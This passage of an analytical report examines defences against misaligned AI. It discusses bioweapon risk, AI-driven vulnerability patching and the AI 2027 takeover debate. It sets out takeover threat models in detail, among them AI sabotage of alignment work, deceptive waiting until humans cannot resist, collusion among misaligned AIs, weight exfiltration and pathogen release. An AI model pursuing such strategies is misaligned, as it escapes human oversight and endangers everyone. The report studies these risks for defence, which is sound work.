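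SecureBio and RAND analysed the trial's transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, as Homeland Security News Wire notes. That may have contributed to the failures, along with a lack of hands-on skill, which many biologists think is the main obstacle and which a chatbot can't teach much of. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the models of late 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already tightened their precautions in 2025, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

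### When the attacker is a misaligned AI

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own initiative, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments towards one, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. What follows is therefore reasoning about a possible attacker and deserves less confidence than the previous pages.

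An AI with this aim might have far more skill and patience than the novices in the trial. It could also run many agents at once that share their findings, as the agents at Hugging Face did. Defences that depend on an attacker tiring or giving up after a setback would weaken the most.

Deterrence would also work differently for an AI. IFP expects screening to deter some attackers, but an AI has no career or liberty to lose. However, flagged orders are reported to the authorities, and even a modest chance of exposure could be a serious deterrent to an AI that needs to stay unnoticed. Customer checks may work better than sequence checks against an AI, because even one that could get a sequence past the software would need a customer whose identity passed the checks, and a person or machine to do the physical work.

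Machines are taking over some laboratory work. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. People still own and supply such laboratories, so they can also check what an AI is doing there. Monrad and colleagues say that Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on automated laboratories and contract research companies. The Belfer Center wants safety rules for *cloud laboratories*, where customers run experiments remotely.

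The strongest protection against an engineered pandemic may be AI's dependence on people, which nobody designed as a defence. People maintain the electricity, chips and cooling that AI runs on, so an AI that killed or incapacitated them would soon lose its own computers. An AI that understood this and aimed to keep running would have a reason to wait until robots could replace those people, as the AI does in the published scenario *AI 2027*. This protection weakens as automation spreads. It also assumes that the attacker plans sensibly, which the agents in July did not always do.

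### Whether resilience would deter an AI

The Belfer Center argues that the usual forms of deterrence are no longer enough for biological weapons. Threats of punishment depend on identifying the attacker, and *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) notes that attackers can hide their work inside legitimate science and that investigators may struggle to trace an attack. The Center proposes making an attack look pointless instead. If a country can detect an outbreak quickly, treat people and recover, an adversary has less reason to think an attack would succeed, spread widely or bring any strategic advantage.

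A simple model shows when this should work. Let $p$ be the attacker's chance of success, $B$ what it gains from success and $L$ what it loses by failing. Attacking is worthwhile if

$$p>\frac{L}{B+L}$$

Resilience lowers the attacker's chance of success, $p$, and better forensic methods raise its loss if it fails, $L$. If the attacker has as much to lose as to gain, it needs a better than even chance of success for the attack to be worthwhile. If its loss would be only a twentieth of its possible gain, a chance of about 5% is enough.

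The deterrence argument works well for a state, which has cities and an economy to lose, but badly for a suicidal terrorist. A misaligned AI could resemble either. An AI that can safely wait would put that safety at risk by attacking, so it might be quite easy to deter. One that expects its developer to retrain or replace it next month has almost nothing to lose. Tracing an attack to its source would also be harder with an AI than with people, as Hugging Face found in July.

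Resilience might, in one respect, deter an AI better than it deters a terrorist. A terrorist may count a limited epidemic as a success, but an AI that wants to take over would have to incapacitate nearly everyone who could switch it off, because any survivors would look for it. Respirators, clean air and food reserves for the people who run power grids and data centres could therefore make the plan fail, even if they protected only a small part of the population. These measures would be a cheap and rather neglected addition to the Belfer Center's list, although a superintelligence would presumably know about the stockpile and plan around it.

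Resilience also has value when it deters nobody. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. If resilience halved all three, the risk would fall to an eighth. If an AI ignored the deterrent and the threat stayed the same, the risk would still fall to a quarter. The Federation adds that resilience shouldn't become an excuse for tolerating risks that could have been prevented earlier. This seems right, because stockpiles don't change an AI's goals, and an AI that gave up on a pathogen could still attack through software.

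## Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

An attack through software usually starts with a *vulnerability*, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner doesn't want. Programmers remove a vulnerability with a *patch*, a change to the code. Finding vulnerabilities used to take skilled people a long time. In 2026 AI made it much easier, and Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a programme to let defenders use their strongest models early.

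### Who had early access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. There were about 50 partners at first, and Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By August other business customers could have a newer model, Mythos 5, scan their code, but they received only its findings (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026).

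OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is easier to join. It has one tier for general defence and another for authorised security research, which offers more capable models. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that "thousands" of professionals take part. He interviewed Max Justicz, a hobbyist who got into the lower tier by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Justicz asked the model to look for bugs like one he had found years earlier, and two hours later it had found a severe flaw affecting servers that run Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. Local governments, community banks, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers can apply, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

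### How many flaws people have repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software in the first month. Organisations with their own programmers could act on the results quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

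Repairs to open-source software were slower. Much of the internet runs on this software, which anyone may use and change, but volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic scans it and reports flaws to the maintainers, usually without having an outside security firm check them first. By late May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and each patch took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

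Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and *Policy Pulse* (2026) record earlier figures from it. OpenAI's counterpart is Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) gives the project's totals. In October, OpenAI had an unreleased model search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind Android phones and much of the cloud. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports the results.

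| Programme | When | Flaws | Patches accepted or released | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 22 May | 1,596 reported | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans | About 1 September | 2,300 reported | 421 | 18% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 2 November | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet | 25 October | 1,995 found | 466 | 23% |
| OpenAI's Linux search | After ten days | 948 confirmed | 61 | 6% |

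Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and counted about three patches. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 flaws still open in November. The true backlog of reported flaws is probably smaller, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch and some of the unchecked reports are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from one such service and rated another six as minor, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). But Anthropic also had nearly 38,000 possible flaws on its list, most of which nobody had yet looked at.

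Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, thinks the results look like "a staggering failure". He counts only 217 repairs because he uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, not the dashboard's total. He also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities he could trace to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws weren't very dangerous, or it could mean the effort is working, since Anthropic normally keeps the details of a flaw secret until maintainers have had time to repair it.

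Garrity's other evidence is stronger. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), he said that far more vulnerabilities were published in the first half of the year, but the number that attackers used was not growing from year to year. Easier discovery hadn't yet produced a wave of attacks, but few attackers had access to a model like Mythos Preview in those months.

People are now the bottleneck in repairing software. In the Linux search, AI agents took 12 hours to list 2,308 possible bugs and another 30 to reproduce 1,724 of them, but OpenAI's researchers had to review every patch before sending it. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

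AI can also write the patches, though people disagree about how good they are. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), only 26% of AI-written patches removed the flaw without causing new problems. Trail of Bits says this benchmark misrepresents AI patching. It checked more than 130 changes from its own work with OpenAI that projects had accepted, and found that 21 had broken something but none had weakened security. Engineers had taken part in those changes, so this doesn't show what AI can do alone. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* found that the best agents correctly repaired about 45 of 63 flaws, up from 33 for a 2025 system. AI is getting better at patching, but installing its patches without checking them is still risky.

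### Why a patch may arrive too late

Software takes unusually little work per person to defend, because a programmer can write a patch once and everyone can copy it, whereas a respirator protects only one person. For example, an estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, so one repair to PHP protects a large part of the web.

The repair of PHP in 2026 also shows that fixing a flaw can take longer than finding a way to exploit it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the PHP Foundation had known about one underlying flaw since 2024, but couldn't find a way to exploit or fix it. Researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol began work on 30 July and found a way to exploit it within two weeks. The repair then took about two months, because it required major changes to PHP's engine. Information leaked two days before the planned release, so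 the maintainers published the patch a day early. They made no patch for PHP 8.1 or older versions, so websites still running those versions remain exposed until they upgrade.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then try to exploit it before everyone has installed the patch. Security Today's *Unapplied Patches Drive Majority of Open Source Breaches* (2026) describes a survey in which 61.4% of the organisations that had suffered an incident said they had not applied an available patch.

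Organisations often delay updates because they can break other software the organisations depend on. IBM and Red Hat therefore rewrite patches to fit the old versions their customers still run. They say they have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that they haven't named the libraries or rated the flaws. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how much the fixes achieved.

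An attacker often needs only one machine that somebody forgot. If a company has $n$ machines and each has a chance $u$ of missing a patch, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is exposed is

$$1-(1-u)^n$$

If each of a company's 200 machines independently has a 99% chance of being patched, there is an 87% chance that at least one is unpatched. The company can limit the damage by isolating its machines from one another, so that a break-in on one doesn't give the attacker access to the rest. OpenAI recommends isolation tools such as Firecracker, but Anthropic's list of published vulnerabilities includes a serious one in Firecracker.

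Old equipment may never get a patch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect any system they can't scan, patch or monitor properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A bank can probably do this, but a small rural water company may have nobody to do the work and no replacement for the old system.

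### What the newest models can break into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model must break into on its own. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale in July, completed it in seven of ten attempts, according to OpenAI. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had about three months' head start, and repairing PHP alone took two months.

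AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that two models had solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike the earlier range, had no planted way in.

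| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI told the models to take control of the research department's Windows systems and gave them no further guidance. They devised experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. Installing every available patch might not have stopped them.

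Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' stronger protections, and a misconfigured router let the models skip a stage. The range had automatic defences, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. The lack of monitoring matters because monitoring did better than hardening during the July break-in at Hugging Face. The NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

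OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability in September, its first model to reach that level. One way for a model to qualify is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal, which fairly describes Zero Energy. In May AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability in METR's tests was doubling every 4.2 months. If that pace continued for a year, the tasks would become about seven times longer, and maintainers are unlikely to speed up by as much.

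### Proving that code is correct

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs that testers try. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that, for every possible input, a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. A specification might require that the program never write outside the memory reserved for it. A large share of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic has published break this rule. Proving that a program follows it would rule out all such attacks on that program, including ones nobody had thought of.

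Most hardening requires the defender to foresee the attack. With verification, the defender has to state what must not happen, but does not have to foresee how an attacker would try to cause it.

The drawback of proving software correct has been the amount of work it takes. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers verified in 2009. It had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but the proof took about 200,000. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines, so proving it correct by hand isn't feasible. AI could greatly reduce the work, and a defender wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a separate, much simpler program checks every step.

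Proof checkers can also have bugs that make them accept invalid proofs. Trail of Bits joked that a bug in Lean, a popular proof checker, had given it a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a margin, while the real proof is well over a hundred pages long.

Even a valid proof covers only the properties in the specification. A program can satisfy a rule against revealing a password and still leak it through the time it takes to answer, if the rule doesn't cover timing. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. A verified login system will correctly admit anyone who has the right password, including a thief. Verified code would have accepted the exposed Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found in July.

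### A step that many routes share

An AI is software, so anything it does in the world has to start from a computer. It might break into a laboratory's ordering system to get a pathogen, into a utility to disrupt the power supply, or into an official's email to find material for blackmail. Better software security would make each of these harder, as well as any unforeseen attack that involves breaking into a computer system. DNA screening, by contrast, protects only one step of one route.

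But an AI that rents servers, orders equipment from a catalogue and pays freelancers to assemble it uses every system as its owner intended, so there is no flaw to patch. It could earn the money through ordinary paid work. A helper inside a company could also give it a password. Defenders would need other measures, such as checks on customers and on unusual payments. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, for example, an attacker got into a customer's email account and then made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank notice and stop the payment, which a patch to the bank's software probably wouldn't have done.

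Suppose an attacker has a chance $p$ of succeeding by its best route that requires an intrusion, and a chance $q$ by its best route that doesn't. An attacker that knows both chances will take the route with the better one, so perfect software security can lower its chance of success from $p$ to $q$ but no further. Defenders can therefore remove up to two-thirds of the risk if $p$ is 30% and $q$ is 10%, but none of it if both are 30%.

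For a misaligned AI near human level, $q$ is probably much lower than $p$. Hiring people is slow, and any of them might become suspicious and report it, whereas a break-in can be over in hours without anybody meeting the attacker. Nobody can estimate either number for a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put $q$ close to one, since they expect it to start a religion or buy robots if necessary.

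Many AIs would also have to break out of their developer's systems before they could hire anyone unobserved. Security at AI companies therefore also protects against attacks that involve no further hacking, including those that use lawful purchases. An AI doesn't need to break out if its weights are public, or if a customer has already given it a bank account and permission to spend. For other models, the developer's own network is probably the most valuable place to harden, and the companies' record of securing their networks in 2026 was poor.

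### Whether the repairer would be dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to secure the whole internet would itself be dangerous. They accept that weak AIs could patch many superficial problems, but argue that the problems run deep. If Anyone Builds It says the American telephone network, for example, is so easy to hack that foreign spies can listen to officials' calls, while regulators struggle to fix the flaw.

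The example shows how slowly people repair old systems more than it shows a need for greater intelligence. Even an AI that knew exactly how to fix the network would need somebody to pay for new equipment and install it.

The events of 2026 provide better evidence for their argument. Finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped to repair PHP, was also one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because the skill that made it useful to defenders could also help attackers.

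Much of this repair work doesn't need the most dangerous models. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning tool to business customers, those customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using the tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. A repairing AI can also work on one program at a time, without the internet access that would make it a threat, while people or simpler tools check its patches.

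This approach works well when attackers have tools similar to the defenders'. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same vulnerabilities. The duplicate reports are a nuisance for maintainers but a good sign for security, because attackers with those tools would also tend to find flaws that have already been reported. Patching those flaws removes much of what such attackers could find.

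A more capable attacker would find other flaws, and many seem to remain. In an early run of OpenAI's Linux search, agents claimed 200 successful attacks, and reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different unknown flaw from the intended one. GPT-5.6 Sol could break into websites through PHP but never solved Zero Energy, which its successors solved every time. Repairs by weaker models would probably leave a superintelligence many ways in. Parts of a system that had been proved correct would hold up better, but only against attacks that the specification covers.

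## The dispute over how AI 2027 ends

Filters, patches and DNA screening look weak against a superintelligence, at least when defenders have only today's tools. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this comparison is unfair because if AI gives an attacker extraordinary powers, it should give defenders some of them too. He made this argument in July 2025 in reply to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the reply on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and he and other researchers debated it in the comments.

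### How the scenario ends

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By September 2027 OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. OpenBrain's staff find signs of this, but no proof. For example, adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been devoting part of their ability to sabotaging the work. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

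Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 gains power mostly by giving officials excellent advice, lobbying well and obeying the law. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and says its plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

In 2028 the American and Chinese governments, each urged on by its own AI, hand over weapons and factories to the AIs. By the end of that year the factories are making a million new robots a month. The two countries make peace in 2029 and agree to replace both AIs with a single one, Consensus-1. The two old AIs help design it and secretly build it to pursue their own goals.

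In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. But AI 2027 says people probably had their last chance to keep control in December 2027, two and a half years earlier. By 2030, Consensus-1 controls the robots and has captured the political institutions, and everyone knows that people would lose a fight.

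AI 2027 compares writing its scenario to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It still describes specific actions by the AI, because a story in which the AI simply finds some way to win would have lost much of its value. It also includes a second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) he accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument. He objects that only the leading AI benefits from it. By 2029 the scenario has cures for cancer and even ageing, yet everyone else's defences seem roughly unchanged.

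He starts with the pathogen. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant infection tests by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, each infected person passes the disease to $1/(4\times3\times1.5)=1/18$ as many people. That should be enough to stop even measles, in which one case typically infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. Constant sequencing of environmental samples would also make it hard for a pathogen to reach everyone unnoticed.

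Most of these defenses work by reducing spread from person to person. An AI with drones everywhere could release a pathogen directly into a great many buildings, and reducing transmission would then help much less.

Buterin also expects defenders to install these measures quickly. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He imagines a wearable device that makes and injects treatments as soon as it detects an infection. He admits his biological defences don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, and that a biological war would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thinks defenders could deter an attack even if they would fall far short of winning, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

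Deterrence of this kind already works in the scenario. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. While it waits, people give it more power. Deterrence therefore helps only if the defenders grow stronger relative to the AI during the delay.

Buterin's defences depend on three conditions: Consensus-1 must not control all the local police and security forces, must not be able to hack everyone else's defences at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments rely on one big supplier or choose local and open-source systems. He then addresses hacking and persuasion, because pessimists often assume that defenders will lose on both.

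He thinks defenders against hacking have the advantage in the long run. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many bugs, but developers who have one too can find the bugs before they release the program. He expects some flaws to remain in unimportant software, and in programs whose owners haven't worked out exactly what they want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. His evidence that bug rates are falling is thin, since it consists of a graph he got from an AI research tool.

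Buterin argues more convincingly that the scenario is inconsistent. It involves 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as people. If they couldn't write code without security flaws, he says, superintelligence would be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. But in the scenario the copies work for the attacker, so they could write secure code and keep it to themselves. And in 2026 AI found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them, which looks more like Buterin's short run than his long run.

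To defend people against persuasion, Buterin wants a less centralised internet and a personal AI that runs on the user's own device and is loyal to the user. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on a phone, is an early example. A person facing a superhuman persuader would have help from an analyst only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. Buterin doesn't expect everyone to have such an AI in time, but thinks it would be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the important decisions.

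A personal analyst would be more useful against fraud than against Agent-5. Agent-5 gives better advice than anyone else, and an analyst checking that advice for lies would often find nothing wrong. The harm comes from the authority that officials give Agent-5 in return.

### Defensive acceleration

The reply is part of a broader programme that Buterin calls *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wants people to develop technology quickly, but to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack. The "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin introduced the programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) and discussed it with Rob Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024).

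Buterin sorts these technologies by what they defend against: large physical threats such as tanks, small ones such as viruses, clearly hostile information such as fraud, and information that may or may not be hostile, such as possible misinformation. His favourite historical example is Switzerland, whose mountains he thinks protected it from invasion and so helped it keep a free and decentralised government. He wants technology to give other places similar protection. For example, he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, so many more people would survive if villages had their own solar power and food production. He is warier of weapons, because an owner who is trustworthy now may not remain so.

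Buterin also wants to do more to protect the targets of attacks ("armor the sheep") and less to hunt the attackers. Hunting every attacker would require one power to watch everyone, and a misaligned AI could take over the surveillance system and turn it against people. He has the same worry about helping one well-meaning company win the AI race. If the winner's AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist it.

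He therefore opposes racing to beat China, and thinks restricting open-weight models has risks of its own because it could let one developer get too far ahead. He still supports root-cause defence, including alignment research, transparency rules for AI companies and a slowdown, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

Kokotajlo agrees with much of this, including the danger of a single dominant AI and the risk in opposing open source. But he thinks armour isn't always practical. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is similar. The world might tolerate misalignment in weaker AIs, but the most powerful ones have to be aligned at all times.

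Another difficulty is that people often don't build defences even when they are cheap. Buterin complained to Wiblin that work on vaccines and indoor air had stalled once people were tired of thinking about Covid-19, although many of the missing measures would cost governments $5 billion at most. Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's reply, objected to the general idea that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why, if so, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Even after Covid-19, he said, governments didn't shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defence.

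Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample. Defenders got a head start there, but only because one company controlled access to the dangerous tool and chose to help them.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including the pathogen, and that a rival company with an aligned AI could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. He also suspects that a real takeover would be messier than his scenario, and more like a war. His main objection is that there would be no such rival. He imagines the leading AI companies spending 2028 buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors, so misaligned AIs would develop nearly all the new technology, including the defences.

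Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, makes the same point about defences. In the scenario all the best AIs are allied, so they could fail to produce an invention that would block the takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Viliam, another commenter, suggested that an AI might invent an unusual virus and then supply filters that stop every virus except that one. Demski also thinks the AI's real method would probably be better than any plan people can name, as in the chess argument.

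The loyal personal analyst has the same problem, since nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, thinks it matters more whether people can tell if an AI is aligned. The AIs would have to stop people from finding a reliable test, possibly for a long time, and he thinks this could seriously constrain AIs that were only somewhat superhuman.

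Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeover, argues that refusing to help with defence could expose a misaligned AI. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for the same. If the experts thought of a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the staff could train the AI to stop holding back.

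Kokotajlo replies that if outside experts listed the best ways for OpenAI to avoid concentrating power, the company probably wouldn't be doing any of the top ten, yet few people would treat this as proof of bad intentions. An AI could similarly make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thinks OpenBrain's staff would have much more power over their AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agrees that this would be true at a company where everyone distrusts the AI and wants defences, but he had pictured leaders who trust it and a few worried junior employees.

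Davidson himself doubts that a company would go to this much trouble. His test also reveals only omissions that human experts can recognise, so it would not reveal that the AI had left out a defence only it could have thought of.

Demski's objection is also limited, because people already know how to make filters, lamps and respirators and can install them without a superintelligence. A misaligned AI couldn't block these defences by doing poor research, so it would have to persuade governments not to buy them or wait until it controlled the factories. The objection is much stronger against Buterin's wearable injector, which probably only a very advanced AI could design. Defenders should therefore start with the defences that people can build and check for themselves, before they depend on AI for the rest.

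### How far behind the aligned AIs would be

Even if an aligned rival existed, it might be too far behind. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was rapidly improving itself. But he expects that aligning an AI would delay a company by more than three months.

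These delays matter because in *AI 2027* Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, a three-month lag equals about 13 years of ordinary progress, and a six-month lag about 26.

Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be fine, because rolling out physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover both take years. He and Kokotajlo can each be right about different defences. A defender whose software was 26 years out of date would be helpless against hacking, but its filters would still stop particles. The scenario supports Davidson on timing, since the AI spends years building robots before it attacks. But defenders would need money and permission during those years, and in the scenario the officials who could provide them are taking advice from Agent-5.

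Kokotajlo also points out that a country could survive the first strike and still lose. Even if France's power grid could resist superintelligent hacking, he says, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the two largest economies. Buterin's first condition, local control of security, partly answers this. Finnveden doubts that police forces could match a national military, but suggests that the military could use AIs from several companies so that no single AI controlled all of it.

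Amodei says the leading American companies in 2026 are rarely more than a few months apart. That is closer to the world Buterin prefers than to one dominated by OpenBrain. But having several companies helps only if at least one of them has an aligned AI. Demski thinks even hundreds of companies might not be enough, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

### Whether misaligned AIs would cooperate

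Finnveden expects that several superintelligences, if all were misaligned, would cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. GideonF, another commenter, suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three AIs shared everything equally, each would get a third, but people might offer one of them 80% for help defeating the other two.

Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, and either alliance would win. Let $h$ be the chance that people keep their promise, and $a$ the chance that the other AIs keep theirs. The AI should then side with people if

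$$0.8h>\frac{a}{3}$$

If it fully trusts the other AIs, it needs only about a 42% chance that people will pay.

Davidson thinks people have some advantages in such a negotiation. They can make promises through legal institutions that they intend to keep, whereas an AI planning to break the law and deceive people is a less credible partner. One defector could also expose all the other AIs. An AI that gained little from resources beyond a certain point might accept far less than 80%.

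Finnveden supports offering deals but wouldn't rely on them. Even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover, he thinks the chance that people would make one is below 50%. He adds that above some level of AI ability, people probably couldn't judge the AIs' accusations against one another. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks any deal with a superintelligence would be fake because people could neither enforce nor verify it, and the AI would tamper with any tools it gave them for checking. That seems right if people have no trustworthy AI to help them, but too strong if they have one that is only slightly weaker than the superintelligence.

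Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defensive AI in time. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario with several close rivals. OpenBrain's two American competitors start 2027 only a month behind it, and one of them builds an aligned AI, Elara-3. OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights and allies itself with China's misaligned AI. Agent-4 later spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries start using it.

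The two misaligned AIs estimate their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. They have access to conventional and biological weapons, but the United States has more computing power and will soon make Elara-3 much stronger than they are. They offer Elara-3 a deal that leaves people the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts after negotiating, and the White House agrees.

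Close rivals save humanity in this story, although people lose three-quarters of space. The story is weak evidence for Buterin's view, because its author also made alignment slightly easier and the American government more competent than in *AI 2027*. The author was more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". But the story gives a plausible example of Finnveden's worry, since the misaligned AIs cooperate as long as neither can seize power alone.

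### Defenders who have to obey the law

Barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that an aligned AI might also be handicapped by having to obey the law, because its owners would be liable if it didn't. An attacking AI could hack its way onto other people's servers, steal money and blackmail officials. A defending AI working for a private security company would have few powers outside its clients' systems. One working for the police could act only within their jurisdiction and only after the attacker had broken a law. Armies and secret services have more freedom, but using it might start a war.

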